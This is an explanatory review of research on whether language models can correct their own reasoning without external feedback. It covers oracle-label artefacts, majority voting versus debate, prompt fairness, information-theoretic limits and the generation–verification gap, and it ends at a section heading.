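# The limits of self-correction and self-verification in language models without external feedback

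## What counts as self-correction, and what counts as outside help?

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and similar chatbots, writes text by continuing the text it receives. Self-correction is a procedure in which a model reviews and revises an answer it has already given. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced the name "intrinsic self-correction" for the strict case, in which the model receives no new information, such as a test result, a search result or a person's comment. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues) uses "self-correction" more broadly, for any procedure that refines a model's response while the model is in use, including those that rely on outside tools. The dispute is about the strict case. A model that fixes its program after reading an error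 message has shown that it can use the message, but Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* that such gains do not show that it can recognise its own mistakes.

### How a second answer comes about

Models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given everything in its context: the question, any instructions, and what it has written so far. A sampling procedure then picks one token. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, compares this to throwing a dart at a line of length one, divided into a piece for each token. Each piece is as long as its token's probability, so a token with probability 0.45 covers 45 per cent of the line and is hit 45 per cent of the time. The program adds the chosen token to the context,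 and the model computes the next probabilities from the longer text.

A token's high probability means that it is typical, which doesn't make it true. Mistakes also stay in the text, and the model conditions everything that follows on them. Aboulalaâ calculates that if implausible tokens together hold 3 per cent of the probability at each step, a 500-token answer is practically certain to contain at least one. Most systems therefore remove the least probable tokens before sampling.

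A model generates its answer in the same way when someone asks it to check its work. The first answer, *y*₁, is a draw from P(*y* | *x*), where *x* is the question. The second is a draw from P(*y* | *x*, *y*₁, *r*), where *r* is the request to review the first. P is the same function with the same trained parameters both times, and only the input differs. The input now includes the first answer, which may serve as a useful draft or may pull the second answer towards the same mistake. Stav and colleagues ran their models at temperature zero, a setting that always takes the most probable token, and answers still changed on review, so the longer context was enough to change them.

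The context also contains hidden tags, called chat roles, that mark each stretch of text as coming from the user, the model, a tool or the system. According to OpenAI (2024), the application sets these tags, not the model. When an application returns a first answer to the model, it normally tags the answer as the model's own, but it can tag the same words as the user's.

### The loop and its four outcomes

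The usual self-correction loop calls the model three times, first to answer, then to critique the answer, and then to revise it. Some researchers skip the critique and ask directly for a revised answer. Huang and colleagues published full transcripts of the three-call version, run with GPT-3.5 on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. In one transcript, the model has to work out how much Terry spends on yogurt in 30 days if he eats 2 a day and they cost $5.00 for 4.

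GPT-3.5 first answered $75, which is correct because half a pack a day costs $2.50 and the total covers 30 days. The next prompt was "Review your previous answer and find problems with your answer." In its critique, the model again calculated $2.50 a day, but multiplied it by 15, the number of packs, instead of 30, the number of days, and got $37.50. When the final prompt asked for an improved answer, the model repeated $37.50.

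So the review turned a right answer into a wrong one. If it had left $75 alone, the answer would have stayed right, as happened in another transcript, about a count of sheep. If the model had started with $37.50, the review could have corrected the answer or left it wrong, and changing one wrong number to another counts as leaving it wrong. *Confidence v.s. Critique* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) labels each of these four outcomes. Stav and colleagues counted the outcomes for five recent models, and the last column below gives their figures for one of these, DeepSeek V3.1, on multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, an expert-level test.

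| Outcome | Yogurt problem | Label in Yang and colleagues | DeepSeek V3.1, share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right stays right | $75 → $75 | confident | 5.0% |
| Right becomes wrong | $75 → $37.50 | unconfident | 8.5% |
| Wrong becomes right | $37.50 → $75 | critical | 15.0% |
| Wrong stays wrong | $37.50 → $37.50 | stubborn | 71.5% |

Accuracy rose from 13.5 to 20.0 per cent, even though the review made most of the initially right answers wrong. The retention rate, the share of initially right answers that are still right after revision, was 37 per cent (5.0 out of 13.5). The repair rate, the share of initially wrong answers that become right, was 17 per cent (15.0 out of 86.5). Yang and colleagues, who introduced both rates, call them the confidence level (CL) and the critique score (CS).

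To correct a wrong answer other than by luck, a model has to notice that something is wrong, locate the faulty step and repair it. In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) separate finding a mistake from correcting it, and they count a mistake as found only if the model names the exact step. Noticing a mistake and locating it are different skills. In one example from their data, a model sorts four words alphabetically in numbered steps. The fourth step drops the word "hypochlorite", the fifth puts it back, and the final list is correct. Someone would have to read the steps to find the mistake, because the final list shows no sign of it.

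A model can also fix its answer without correctly locating the mistake. In another of the transcripts from Huang and colleagues, Christina invites 16 friends and needs 0.75 gift bags per invited guest, because a quarter of them will not come. Each bag costs $2. GPT-3.5 subtracted the absent quarter twice and answered $18. After review, it gave the correct answer, $24, but the critique identified the mistake as the statement that she needs 0.75 bags per invited guest, which is given in the problem.

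### Three neighbouring procedures

In self-verification, a model judges its own answer, whether or not it then revises it. A program can use the verdict to withhold an answer or to choose among several. *More Yap Less Meaning*, a 2026 paper on small models, describes one such method, SelfCheck, which regenerates the intermediate steps of a solution and compares them with the originals. Yang and colleagues hold that self-correction must begin with such a verdict, since without an outside verifier the model has to decide for itself whether to keep the answer. But nothing in the sampling process enforces this, and a model asked to revise can write a different answer without having judged the old one.

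Majority voting, also called self-consistency, means sampling several answers to the same question and taking the most common. No sample has any other in its context, so there is no revision, and Kamoi and colleagues exclude the method from self-correction on that ground. They add that it presupposes a model that gets the right answer reasonably often. It is still the natural rival, because three calls spent on answer, critique and revision could have bought three votes. (Some detectors of invented facts also compare repeated samples.)

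A reasoning model is trained, mostly by reinforcement learning (trial and error with a reward), to write a long chain of thought before it answers. This chain may include checks and revisions. Later tokens are still conditioned on earlier ones, but the model has not yet committed to an answer, so there is often no clear initial answer to compare with the final one. Kamoi and colleagues distinguish post-hoc correction, which starts from a finished answer, from correction at generation time, which works on intermediate steps. A model can do both. In experiments by Stav and colleagues, Gemini Pro gained little from reviewing its answers. They suggest that it may already have corrected itself while reasoning, or that it had few errors left to fix.

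### What counts as external feedback

External feedback is any information about an answer's quality that the model did not produce itself. The survey by Kamoi and colleagues covers feedback from code interpreters, symbolic reasoners, proof assistants, search engines, Wikipedia, human comments, stronger models, and the known correct answers to test questions.

Proof checkers and unit tests provide external feedback, even when the model wrote all of the proof or code being checked. A proof checker accepts a formal proof only if every step follows by the rules, and a unit test runs code on a chosen input and compares the output with the expected one. These checks are external because a separate program produces the verdict, and the probability the model assigned to a faulty line doesn't affect it.

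Telling a model only that its answer is wrong still counts as outside help, because whoever gives the hint has to know something about the right answer, and the hint reveals part of that knowledge. On a question with five options, it rules one out and raises the chance of a correct blind guess from one in five to one in four. After four such hints, only the right option is left. Researchers call a known correct answer used in this way an oracle label. An oracle label can help even when the model receives no message. If the surrounding program stops the review loop as soon as the answer is right, the model never has a chance to change a right answer to a wrong one.

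Whether a review prompt counts as outside help depends less on its wording than on when it is sent. If an experimenter sends "Find problems with your answer" after every answer, right or wrong, the prompt doesn't reveal whether the answer is correct. Sending it only after wrong answers makes it an oracle label, because the model receives it only when its answer is wrong. The wording can still make a model more likely to change its answer, so Huang and colleagues also tried a neutral version, in which they told the model to assume that the answer could be either correct or incorrect.

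Some cases are borderline. A model can test a proposed solution to a logic puzzle by writing out each condition and checking it. This check may be very reliable, but it is internal because the model generates every token of it. Training is harder to classify. Kamoi and colleagues count models fine-tuned for self-correction (trained further on examples of it) as using external information, because the examples supplied something that prompting alone does not. When it answers, though, such a model has no outside help, so its revisions are intrinsic in the sense that matters to a user.

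### The proposals of 2023

Three proposals from March 2023 made the loop popular. In *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023), one model wrote a draft, then criticised and rewrote it up to four times, with the earlier drafts and critiques kept in the context. Scores rose by about 20 percentage points on average across seven tasks, but the gains varied widely by task. With GPT-4, the preference score for dialogue responses rose from 25.4 to 74.6 per cent, while accuracy on mathematics rose only from 92.9 to 93.1 per cent. In 94 per cent of cases, ChatGPT's feedback on the mathematics problems was "everything looks good", which identified no errors to fix in the rewrite.

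*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) has the model write a short reflection on what went wrong after each failed attempt, and the program includes the latest few reflections in the context of the next attempt. The method scored 91 per cent on HumanEval, a test of Python programming, where GPT-4 had held the record with 80 per cent. The way the system detected failure varied by task. On HotPotQA, a set of questions that require combining several documents, it compared the model's answer with the known answer. For programs, it ran unit tests that the model had written itself. These tests combine self-correction with outside help, because the model can repeat a misunderstanding from the code in the tests, but running the code still shows what it actually does.

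In *Language Models can Solve Computer Tasks*, Kim, Baldi and McAleer (2023) tested a form of self-correction they called recursive criticism and improvement (RCI). It raised accuracy on GSM8K from 78 to 85 per cent, in a loop that stopped once the model's answer matched the known correct answer. Without using the known answers to decide when to stop, they reported, RCI did no better than a single plain answer on half of their reasoning benchmarks and worse on the others.

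Much of this work rested on the hypothesis that recognising an error is easier than avoiding it. The amount by which a model is better at recognising good answers than at producing them is now called the generation–verification gap. Liangming Pan, who studies the reliability of language models at the University of Arizona, recalled in Communications of the ACM's *Self-Correction in Large Language Models* that people commonly believed models could fix their mistakes unaided. Huang and colleagues questioned that belief by asking why a model that can correct its answer did not give the correct one to begin with.

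The puzzle matters in practice because models now act as well as answer questions. Kim and colleagues already applied their loop to an agent, a model that acts on a computer, in their case by keyboard and mouse. It drafted a plan, criticised it and rewrote it before acting. One of their examples was a plan for deleting a file from the command line. An agent can redo a wrong sum, but it may not be able to recover a deleted file. Agents now review their own code and actions, often with no one else checking. A good set of tests gives the agent external feedback on the code it covers. There is often no such feedback on a plan, an e-mail or a decision about which file to delete, so the model's own review is the only check before it acts.

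## Do the reported gains survive when the model is not told whether it was right?

In October 2023, Huang and colleagues reran the loops of Kim and colleagues and of Shinn and colleagues twice, once with the known answers and once without. They chose three benchmarks on which self-correction had seemed to work well. They used all 1,319 GSM8K test problems, 1,221 five-option questions about everyday situations from CommonSenseQA, and the same 100 HotpotQA questions as Shinn and colleagues. The models had to answer the HotpotQA questions without any documents.

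They tested GPT-4 and the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5. They had rejected an earlier version of GPT-3.5 because it almost always judged its first answer to be correct, so the choice of version mattered. To save money, they gave GPT-4 only 200 questions from each of the two larger sets. Each round of review consisted of the usual critique and new answer. They ran at most two rounds, at temperature 1, which leaves a good deal of chance in the output.

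The two runs differed only in when the program stopped. In the first, it compared each answer with the known correct one and stopped as soon as they matched. In the second, it always went through both rounds. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model and benchmark | First answer | With oracle labels, up to two rounds | Without labels, one round | Without labels, two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
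| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0 | 29.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 79.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0 | 59.0 | 49.0 | 43.0 |

Every score rose with the labels and fell after two rounds without them. Some of these differences involve only a few questions. GPT-4 initially got only 9 of its 200 GSM8K problems wrong. With labels it corrected 4 of them, and without labels it finished with 13 fewer correct answers than it started with. But the direction is the same in all six rows, and the drop for GPT-3.5 on CommonSenseQA is far too large to be sampling error.

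Accuracy on CommonSenseQA falls after review because the wrong options are usually related to the question, so a model checking its answer for problems can produce an argument for one of them. GPT-3.5 correctly chose "puncture wound" when asked what a thrust with a sharp sword towards a person would result in. When prompted to review its answer, it responded that fencers use blunted swords and switched to "competition".

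### How the stopping rule gives the answer away

In these runs the model never sees the label. If its first answer is wrong, it gets the same review prompt with or without labels, so its chance of repairing that answer in that round is the same. The difference comes from the right answers, which the stopping rule exempts from review. The retention rate is therefore always 100 per cent, and the score cannot fall whatever the model writes. Without labels, GPT-3.5 lost about half of its right answers on CommonSenseQA in a single round. This is a minimum, because it must have lost one more right answer for every wrong one it repaired.

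Huang and colleagues showed how much the rule is worth by replacing the model's revisions with blind guesses. Suppose that 75.8 per cent of the first answers are right and 24.2 per cent are wrong. The program knows which are wrong, and for each of these it picks at random among the four options not yet tried. A quarter of the guesses succeed:

75.8 + 24.2 ÷ 4 = 81.85

That leaves 18.15 per cent wrong, with three options each:

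81.85 + 18.15 ÷ 3 = 87.9

Two more rounds would bring the guesser's score to 100. GPT-3.5 gained 13.9 points in two rounds, reaching 89.7, but the guesser would have gained 12.1 without reading the question. GPT-4 scored 85.5, below the guesser's 91.0. The guesser has to abandon an option that has failed, whereas GPT-4 could repeat it. GPT-3.5's revisions may have been sensible, but its score of 89.7 is very weak evidence that they were.

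Random guessing does not explain the rise from 75.9 to 84.3 on GSM8K, where GPT-3.5 repaired about a third of its wrong answers, because the word problems have no answer options and a random number almost never solves one. Self-correction may explain the rise, but so may the extra attempts. At temperature 1, the model often gives a different answer when asked the same question again, so a program with the answer key could keep asking until an answer matched. In code generation, researchers call the result pass@k, the share of problems that at least one of *k* attempts solves. Kamoi and colleagues list it among the baselines that some studies of self-correction have used. The critiques in an oracle loop would deserve credit only if the loop beat pass@k with the same number of attempts.

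Experiments with oracle labels are still useful because the model does not have to notice that something is wrong, so any failure that remains lies in locating or repairing the mistake. For example, on GSM8K, even when the program sent back only wrong answers, GPT-3.5 left about two thirds of them wrong after two rounds. The oracle-guided version of Thought-ICS, a later method for revising a chain of reasoning, isolates repair in the same way.

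Huang and colleagues also treat the oracle score as a sign that the model could often reach a correct answer if it had a good enough verifier. For code, a set of unit tests may come close to being that verifier. Kamoi and colleagues take the stricter view that a procedure that needs the answer key cannot settle any question about self-correction, because nobody could use it in practice. That seems right about self-correction as a whole but too strict about repair, which is worth measuring by itself as long as the result is not reported as self-correction.

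### Nine answers against nine answers

Two rounds of review take five calls to the model, so a comparison with a single plain answer flatters them.

Huang and colleagues tested this on multi-agent debate, a relative of the self-correction loop in which several copies of a model answer a question, read each other's answers and then revise their own. Yilun Du and colleagues had reported considerable gains from it earlier in 2023, using 100 GSM8K problems. With the same prompts, three copies of GPT-3.5 and the full test set, Huang and colleagues obtained these results, again in percentages:

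| Responses used | Debate | Majority voting |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | – | 82.5 |
| 6 | 83.2 (one round) | 85.3 |
| 9 | 83.0 (two rounds) | 88.2 |

Debate improved on a single answer, which scored 76.7. But the second round added nothing, while three more votes added 2.9 points. Huang and colleagues conclude that debate is an indirect way of finding the answer that several samples agree on.

The result has held up fairly well on newer and more varied models. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026) tested 23 open-weight models, comparing three rounds of debate among three copies of a model with a majority vote over nine samples. The study used small models because debate has little room to improve a model that already solves nearly every problem. On GSM8K, average accuracy was 87.9 per cent for a single answer, 91.2 for debate and 91.0 for voting. On CommonSenseQA, the figures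 were 72.6, 78.3 and 80.6. Debate also used 3.4 times as many tokens in total as voting, because each copy has to reread what the others wrote, so comparing the two at an equal number of answers favours debate.

The transcripts show that answers in these debates changed from wrong to right more often than from right to wrong, and nearly all the benefit came from the first exchange. Independent samples achieved the same or higher accuracy without any exchange.

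Ferreira and colleagues also found an error that had lowered debate's score. Long transcripts had, without warning, exceeded the context window, the maximum amount of text a model can take in, so some copies of the model were answering with part of the discussion missing. Correcting this moved debate from 1.8 points behind voting to level with it, so an undetected error like this can lead researchers to conclude wrongly that revision fails.

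*Debate or Vote* (2025) treats majority voting as a debate with zero rounds, so the comparison measures what later rounds add. In *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026), debate did only slightly better than voting on average, with many wins and losses cancelling out. *MADIAVE* (2025) reports a clearer advantage for debate in inferring product attributes that a listing only implies. Every method had ten calls to GPT-4o, and debate scored 87.9 per cent, voting 86.7 and a single answer 85.7. The advantage is small, and the methods may have used different numbers of tokens despite having equal calls, but the result is evidence against the claim that voting always wins.

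Solitary revision has been compared with voting less thoroughly than debate has. In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) compared it with debate in models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Debate used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens as solitary revision for equal or lower accuracy. In some configurations, up to 85.5 per cent of the debating copies' decisions went along with the majority answer, and the final vote could discard correct answers that individual copies had produced. This favours letting a model revise alone, but the evidence is weak if a plain vote also beats debate.

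### A good second prompt after a poor first one

The third fault is harder to spot because it is in the wording of the prompts. In one task in *Self-Refine*, by Madaan and colleagues, the model had to write a text that included 20 to 30 given concepts, such as "vest", "piano" and "cupcake". *Self-Refine* reports that revision raised the share of concepts included from 44.0 to 67.0 per cent.

Huang and colleagues noticed that the first prompt did not state that all the concepts had to appear. This requirement became clear only in the review prompt, which asked which concepts were missing. When they ran the original prompts with GPT-3.5, the score rose from 53.0 to 61.1 per cent, using seven calls. They then wrote a new first prompt, without tuning it, that asked for a paragraph including all the concepts. It scored 81.8 per cent in one call. When they applied the original revision procedure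 to these texts, the score fell to 75.1 per cent.

Kamoi and colleagues also judge the first prompts that Madaan and colleagues used for mathematics, code and dialogue to be unfairly weak, because their instructions or worked examples did not fit the task, while the revision prompts did. They found a similar problem in several studies of harmful language, which had a model remove harmful content from its answer without first asking it to avoid such content. Success at this is poor evidence that a model can improve on its own best effort, though a second pass may still be sensible in a product, especially if a single instruction doesn't prevent every harmful reply.

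### Did the critics load the dice?

Liu, Nassereldine and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability*, objected to the "find problems" wording of Huang and colleagues' review prompt and to the temperature of 1, which can flip a model's verdict at random. They set the temperature to zero and compared the original prompts with a version that asked whether the answer was correct or incorrect and a version that avoided both words. On CommonSenseQA, a newer GPT-3.5 started at 75.92 per cent accuracy and ended at 66.34 with the original prompts, 72.56 with the second version and 76.00 with the third. GPT-4 started at 84.11 and ended at 73.55, 82.80 and 84.60, in the same order.

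The objection holds for the losses. With the original wording, GPT-3.5 lost under 10 points, compared with 38 before, though the model version had also changed. With neutral wording it lost nothing. The earlier fall to 38.1 per cent was therefore an extreme case rather than the normal effect of reflection.

A rise from 75.92 to 76.00 per cent on 1,221 questions amounts to one more correct answer. Averaged over all six of Liu and colleagues' benchmarks, GPT-3.5 rose from 74.84 to 75.93 per cent and GPT-4 from 89.09 to 89.65. They report that these average gains are statistically significant, and they may well be, but the method required two additional calls per question and was compared only with the model's first answer.

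Some of their larger gains seem to come from weak first answers. The 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 rose from 74.5 to 88.6 per cent on GSM8K, but the 3-billion version scored 85.2 per cent with its first answers. A larger model in the same family should not be that much worse at school arithmetic, so the first prompt or the required answer format probably suited it badly. In another test, GPT-3.5 first answered CommonSenseQA without giving reasons and scored 75.35 per cent. A review in which it gave reasons before its verdict raised this to 75.92 per cent, the same score it got when the first prompt asked for reasons.

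Huang and colleagues anticipated the argument about wording. They accept that some review prompt would probably raise the score on any given benchmark. But an experimenter who tries prompts until one works has indirectly used the answer key, and could have put the same effort into the first prompt. A prompt chosen for its results on one set of questions should therefore be tested on another. This objection doesn't refute Liu and colleagues, whose neutral wording follows from a principle that anyone could have stated in advance.

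### Conditions for a fair test

Kamoi and colleagues drew these complaints together in a 2024 survey of work published up to May of that year. They argue that much of the disagreement arises because researchers ask whether models can correct themselves without saying which of three questions they mean. The first is whether a model can improve its best first answer using only its own abilities. The second is whether it can improve that answer with outside information. The third is whether the whole procedure, however it works, produces better final answers than other methods.

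Each question calls for a different experiment. For the first, the model must have the same information when it revises as when it answered, and its first answer must be its best effort. This experiment does not need a comparison with majority voting, because a model that reliably turns wrong answers into right ones has corrected itself even if voting would have used less compute. The third question does need that comparison, but the quality of the first answer doesn't matter because only the final result counts.

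If a system searches the web only when it revises, some of its improvement may come from information it could have used in its first answer. Kamoi and colleagues call this design an unfair test of correction but an acceptable test of the final product. Running code is different because the model has to write the code first.

With these distinctions in hand, they found no major work that showed a model correcting itself through prompting alone, under fair conditions, on tasks in general. They did allow exceptions for tasks whose answers are unusually easy to check. Their requirements, together with the guidelines of Huang and colleagues and the lessons of the later disputes, come down to a handful of questions that a reader can put to any claim of self-correction:

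1. Did the known answers play any part, including in deciding when to stop, which answers to revise or which prompt to report?
2. Did the model have anything at the revision stage, such as a document, a tool or extra training, that could have helped it with the first answer?
3. Did the first prompt state the task as fully as the review prompt did?
4. How many right answers did the revision spoil, and how often was the model's verdict on its own answer correct?
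5. If the claim is that revision is the better method, what would majority voting have scored for the same number of calls or tokens?
6. If the claim is that revision fails, was the review prompt neutral, and did the model see the whole of the text it had to review?

Kamoi and colleagues only recommend the fourth item, measuring the quality of the feedback directly, whereas they require most of the other conditions. It matters more than this suggests, because without it a small net gain could come either from good judgement or from many arbitrary changes that happened to help on balance.

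### Newer models without the answer key

Recent papers meet only some of these conditions. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) introduced a benchmark called CorrectBench and found that self-correction methods can improve accuracy, especially on complex reasoning. But this result covers methods that use only the model, methods with outside feedback and methods with additional training, so it doesn't show whether the gains survive when the model is not told whether it was right. The paper also found that reasoning models gained little from further correction, and that a simple prompt to reason step by step was competitive with the more elaborate methods.

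The 2026 experiments by Stav and colleagues are a better test. They gave five models no labels, tools or human comments, and reported losses as well as gains. Revision raised the pooled score on every benchmark, most of all on a logic task whose answers are easy to check, but results varied between models. On the multiple-choice part of BBEH, a set of hard reasoning problems, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite rose from 42.0 to 47.8 per cent, while Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 35.0 to 34.5. These results are hard to reconcile with the blanket claim that models cannot correct themselves. They do not show that revision is the best use of the extra model calls, because Stav and colleagues left sampling and majority voting to future work.

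The guessing calculation is also needed for their multiple-choice results on Humanity's Last Exam, even though no label was involved. With five options, blind guessing scores 20 per cent. Four of the five models began below that, between 9.5 and 16.5 per cent, presumably because the questions contain attractive wrong answers. Such a model can raise its score by changing its answers at random. If DeepSeek V3.1 had replaced every answer with a random choice from the other four options, its score would have risen from 13.5 to about 21.6 per cent. Its actual revisions raised it to 20.0 per cent. Chance cannot explain the gains on the logic task, because a random answer is very unlikely to meet all the conditions.

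## Can thinking again without new information improve an answer in principle?

Thinking again without new information could improve a model's answers to some questions but not to others. A model that gets a question right on its second attempt already had everything it needed on its first, which Huang and colleagues raised as a puzzle about self-correction. Information theory seems to turn this puzzle into a proof that self-correction cannot work, but the proof holds only for the latter questions.

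### The data processing inequality

Information theory measures uncertainty in bits. The entropy H(*W*) of an unknown *W* is one bit for a fair coin and two bits for four equally likely options. The mutual information I(*X*; *W*) is the amount by which seeing *X* reduces the uncertainty about *W*. If someone computes *Y* from *X*, with no other access to *W*, then

I(*Y*; *W*) ≤ I(*X*; *W*)

By the data processing inequality, processing *X* can preserve or lose the information it contains about *W*, but cannot add to it. If a smudged receipt leaves open whether the total was £13 or £18, copying or summarising the receipt will not show which is correct.

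Let *W* be the true answer and *X* everything the model starts with, namely the question and its trained parameters. In self-correction, the model computes a first answer *y*₁ from *X*, then a second answer *y*₂ from *X* and *y*₁. Sampling adds random numbers, but these are unrelated to *W*. The two answers together therefore carry no more information about *W* than *X* did.

That much is correct, but the second answer can still be better than the first. What *X* contains sets the limit, and the first answer may fall far short of it. The inequality would limit the second answer to the information in the first only if the model wrote the second from the first alone, without rereading the question. Majority voting shows that the shortfall can be large. On GSM8K, a vote among nine samples was far more accurate than a single answer, although the samples contained nothing that was not already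 in the question and the model.

In mathematics the inequality hardly constrains anything. The question determines the answer, so H(*W* | *X*) is zero, and in this sense no uncertainty about the answer remains once the question is known. For example, a pupil who gets a long division wrong had all the information needed to get it right.

### What a limited reader can use

In *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) trace the oddity to Claude Shannon's standard measure of information, which assumes that the reader has unlimited computing power. Their example is a set of encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent. The messages have high mutual information with the opponent's plans, because unlimited computation would decrypt them, but they are useless to an analyst who cannot break the code. Decrypting them would make them useful to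 the analyst, even though it adds no information by Shannon's measure.

Xu and colleagues therefore define information relative to a set 𝒱 of predictors that the reader is able to run. The remaining uncertainty, H_𝒱(*Y* | *X*), is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the best predictor in 𝒱 gives to the true value of *Y* after seeing *X*. Usable information is the reduction that *X* brings:

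I_𝒱(*X* → *Y*) = H_𝒱(*Y*) − H_𝒱(*Y* | *X*)

If 𝒱 contains every possible function, I_𝒱 equals Shannon's mutual information. If 𝒱 is smaller, the data processing inequality can fail. For example, suppose *t* is the decryption procedure and 𝒱 is a class of programs that read ordinary language. Then I_𝒱(*X* → *Y*) is close to zero, and I_𝒱(*t*(*X*) → *Y*) is greater.

A language model, too, can do only a limited amount of computation before producing the next token. A first attempt with its working written out is a processed version of the question, and the model may be able to reach an answer from it that it could not reach from the question alone.

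The same theory does not rule out that reviewing a draft makes the answer worse. Xu and colleagues require that the reader always be able to ignore *X*, which keeps usable information from being negative. A model reviewing its own draft is one fixed function rather than the best choice from a set, and nothing guarantees that it can ignore a misleading draft in its context.

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) argue more boldly in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that computation can create information for an observer with limited computing power. One of their examples is AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at chess by playing against itself, without learning from human games. The rules and the learning algorithm can be described briefly, so by classical measures the trained network contains almost no additional information. Yet storing what the network has learned about openings,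 tactics and the value of pieces takes megabytes.

Their own measure uses only programs that can run within a time limit *T*. It is based on the program *P* that minimises the length of *P* plus the average number of bits needed to encode the data using *P*. The length of *P* is the epiplexity, the structure that an observer with that time limit can learn from the data. The average number of encoding bits is the time-bounded entropy, the part of the data that looks random to that observer.

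Computation can increase either quantity. Finzi and colleagues trained language models to predict the results of three cellular automata, which are rows of cells that repeatedly update by a fixed rule. The models soon learned to predict rule 15, made no progress on the output of rule 30, which they could not distinguish from noise, and kept learning new structure from rule 54. The three rules are about equally simple and took the same amount of computation to run. So extra computation can yield structure, noise or very little, and epiplexity does not measure whether the structure is useful for a particular task. A model's critique of its own answer may likewise add structure, noise or very little.

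Extra computation can improve a real model's answers even when the added text is meaningless. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) replaced the reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated to the length of the original reasoning. On 1,000 hard factual questions, accuracy was 20.6 per cent with reasoning switched off and 26.2 per cent with the filler. A single "Let me think." helped less, so switching the model into its reasoning mode does not explain the whole gain. Since the filler contained no clue to any answer, the extra steps must have helped the model use something already in its parameters.

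The benefit of filler on these questions shrank once it exceeded 2,048 tokens, and no amount of filler matched real reasoning. When the model actually reasoned, it also recalled related facts, which made the right answer easier to retrieve. If it made up some of those facts, its final answer was more likely to be wrong.

### A factorisation and a birth date

Suppose a model has to find two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051, and it answers 87 × 93. Multiplying these gives 8,091, so the answer is wrong. The model can try again, and the same check confirms 83 × 97 when it reaches that pair. Finding 83 by dividing by each prime in turn takes 23 divisions, but checking a proposed answer takes one multiplication. The question contained all the information needed, so the model lacked only the computation. Because checking takes less computation than searching, a model that cannot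 reliably find the factors may still reliably reject wrong ones.

Now suppose the question is on what day of the year a certain village schoolteacher was born, and nothing in the model's training data bears on it. If the model answers 14 March, it has about a 1 in 365 chance of being right. If it reconsiders and answers 2 June, the chance is still about 1 in 365, and further revisions would not change that. Here I(*X*; *W*) is zero, so the model has nothing from which to work out the date, even with unlimited computing power.

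From outside, though, a fact that a model never learned looks the same as one it learned but cannot retrieve. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, separated the two cases using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They gave each model the original passage up to the point where the fact appeared, and counted the fact as stored if the model could usually complete it. They then asked about the fact in several ways, without the passage. Frontier models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95 to 98 per cent of the facts but could not recall 25 to 33 per cent without a chain of thought. When models thought before answering, they recovered 40 to 65 per cent of the stored facts that they could not recall directly.

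A second attempt may therefore be worthwhile when the model gives a wrong birth date for someone with a Wikipedia page, but not when it gives one for the schoolteacher. The answer alone doesn't show which case applies.

### The generation–verification gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, turned the idea that checking is easier than answering into a quantity. Let J(*f*) be the average score of answers drawn from a model *f*. A verifier *g*, which may be the same model, grades each answer, and a rule *w* turns the grades into weights, for instance by keeping every answer above a threshold and discarding the rest. Write *f*[*w*(*û*_g)] for the distribution of answers after this reweighting. The generation–verification gap is the improvement:

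gap(*f*, *g*) = J(*f*[*w*(*û*_g)]) − J(*f*)

For example, suppose a model answers a question correctly 40 per cent of the time and, as a verifier, accepts 90 per cent of its right answers and 30 per cent of its wrong ones. Of every 100 answers, it accepts 36 right ones and 18 wrong ones. Accuracy among the accepted answers is 36 out of 54, or 67 per cent, so the gap is 27 points. If the model also accepted 90 per cent of its wrong answers, the gap would be zero. Verification improves accuracy on a given question only if the model accepts right answers more often than wrong ones. It can do so with the factorisation but not with the schoolteacher's birthday.

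Song and colleagues had models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families answer each question 128 times and grade their own answers. On a set of trivia questions, Qwen-2 models answered up to 41 per cent correctly, but filtering the answers by these grades raised accuracy by less than one percentage point. They argue that a model either learned the fact or did not, so checking its answer adds little.

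Four-by-four sudoku should suit self-checking far better. Filling in a large sudoku requires a search, while checking a finished grid only requires looking for repeated numbers. The largest Qwen-2 model, with 72 billion parameters, solved 8.8 per cent of the puzzles, and filtering by its own grades raised this by 17 points. The 7-billion-parameter version solved 2.1 per cent and gained nothing from filtering. A particular model may therefore be unable to check an answer even when checking it is mathematically easy.

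These results concern filtering, which can only keep or discard answers, whereas self-correction has to write a better one. In *A Theoretical Understanding of Self-Correction through In-context Alignment*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) prove that writing a better answer is possible in a simplified setting. Their transformer, the type of network behind current language models, receives a question together with several earlier answers and a grade for each. With suitable parameters, the network shifts its output towards the better-graded answers, as a step of training would, but without changing its parameters. If the grades are inaccurate, it shifts in the wrong direction. The theorem shows that suitable parameters exist for a task much simpler than language, but not whether ordinary training finds them.

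### Answers that a model holds at low probability

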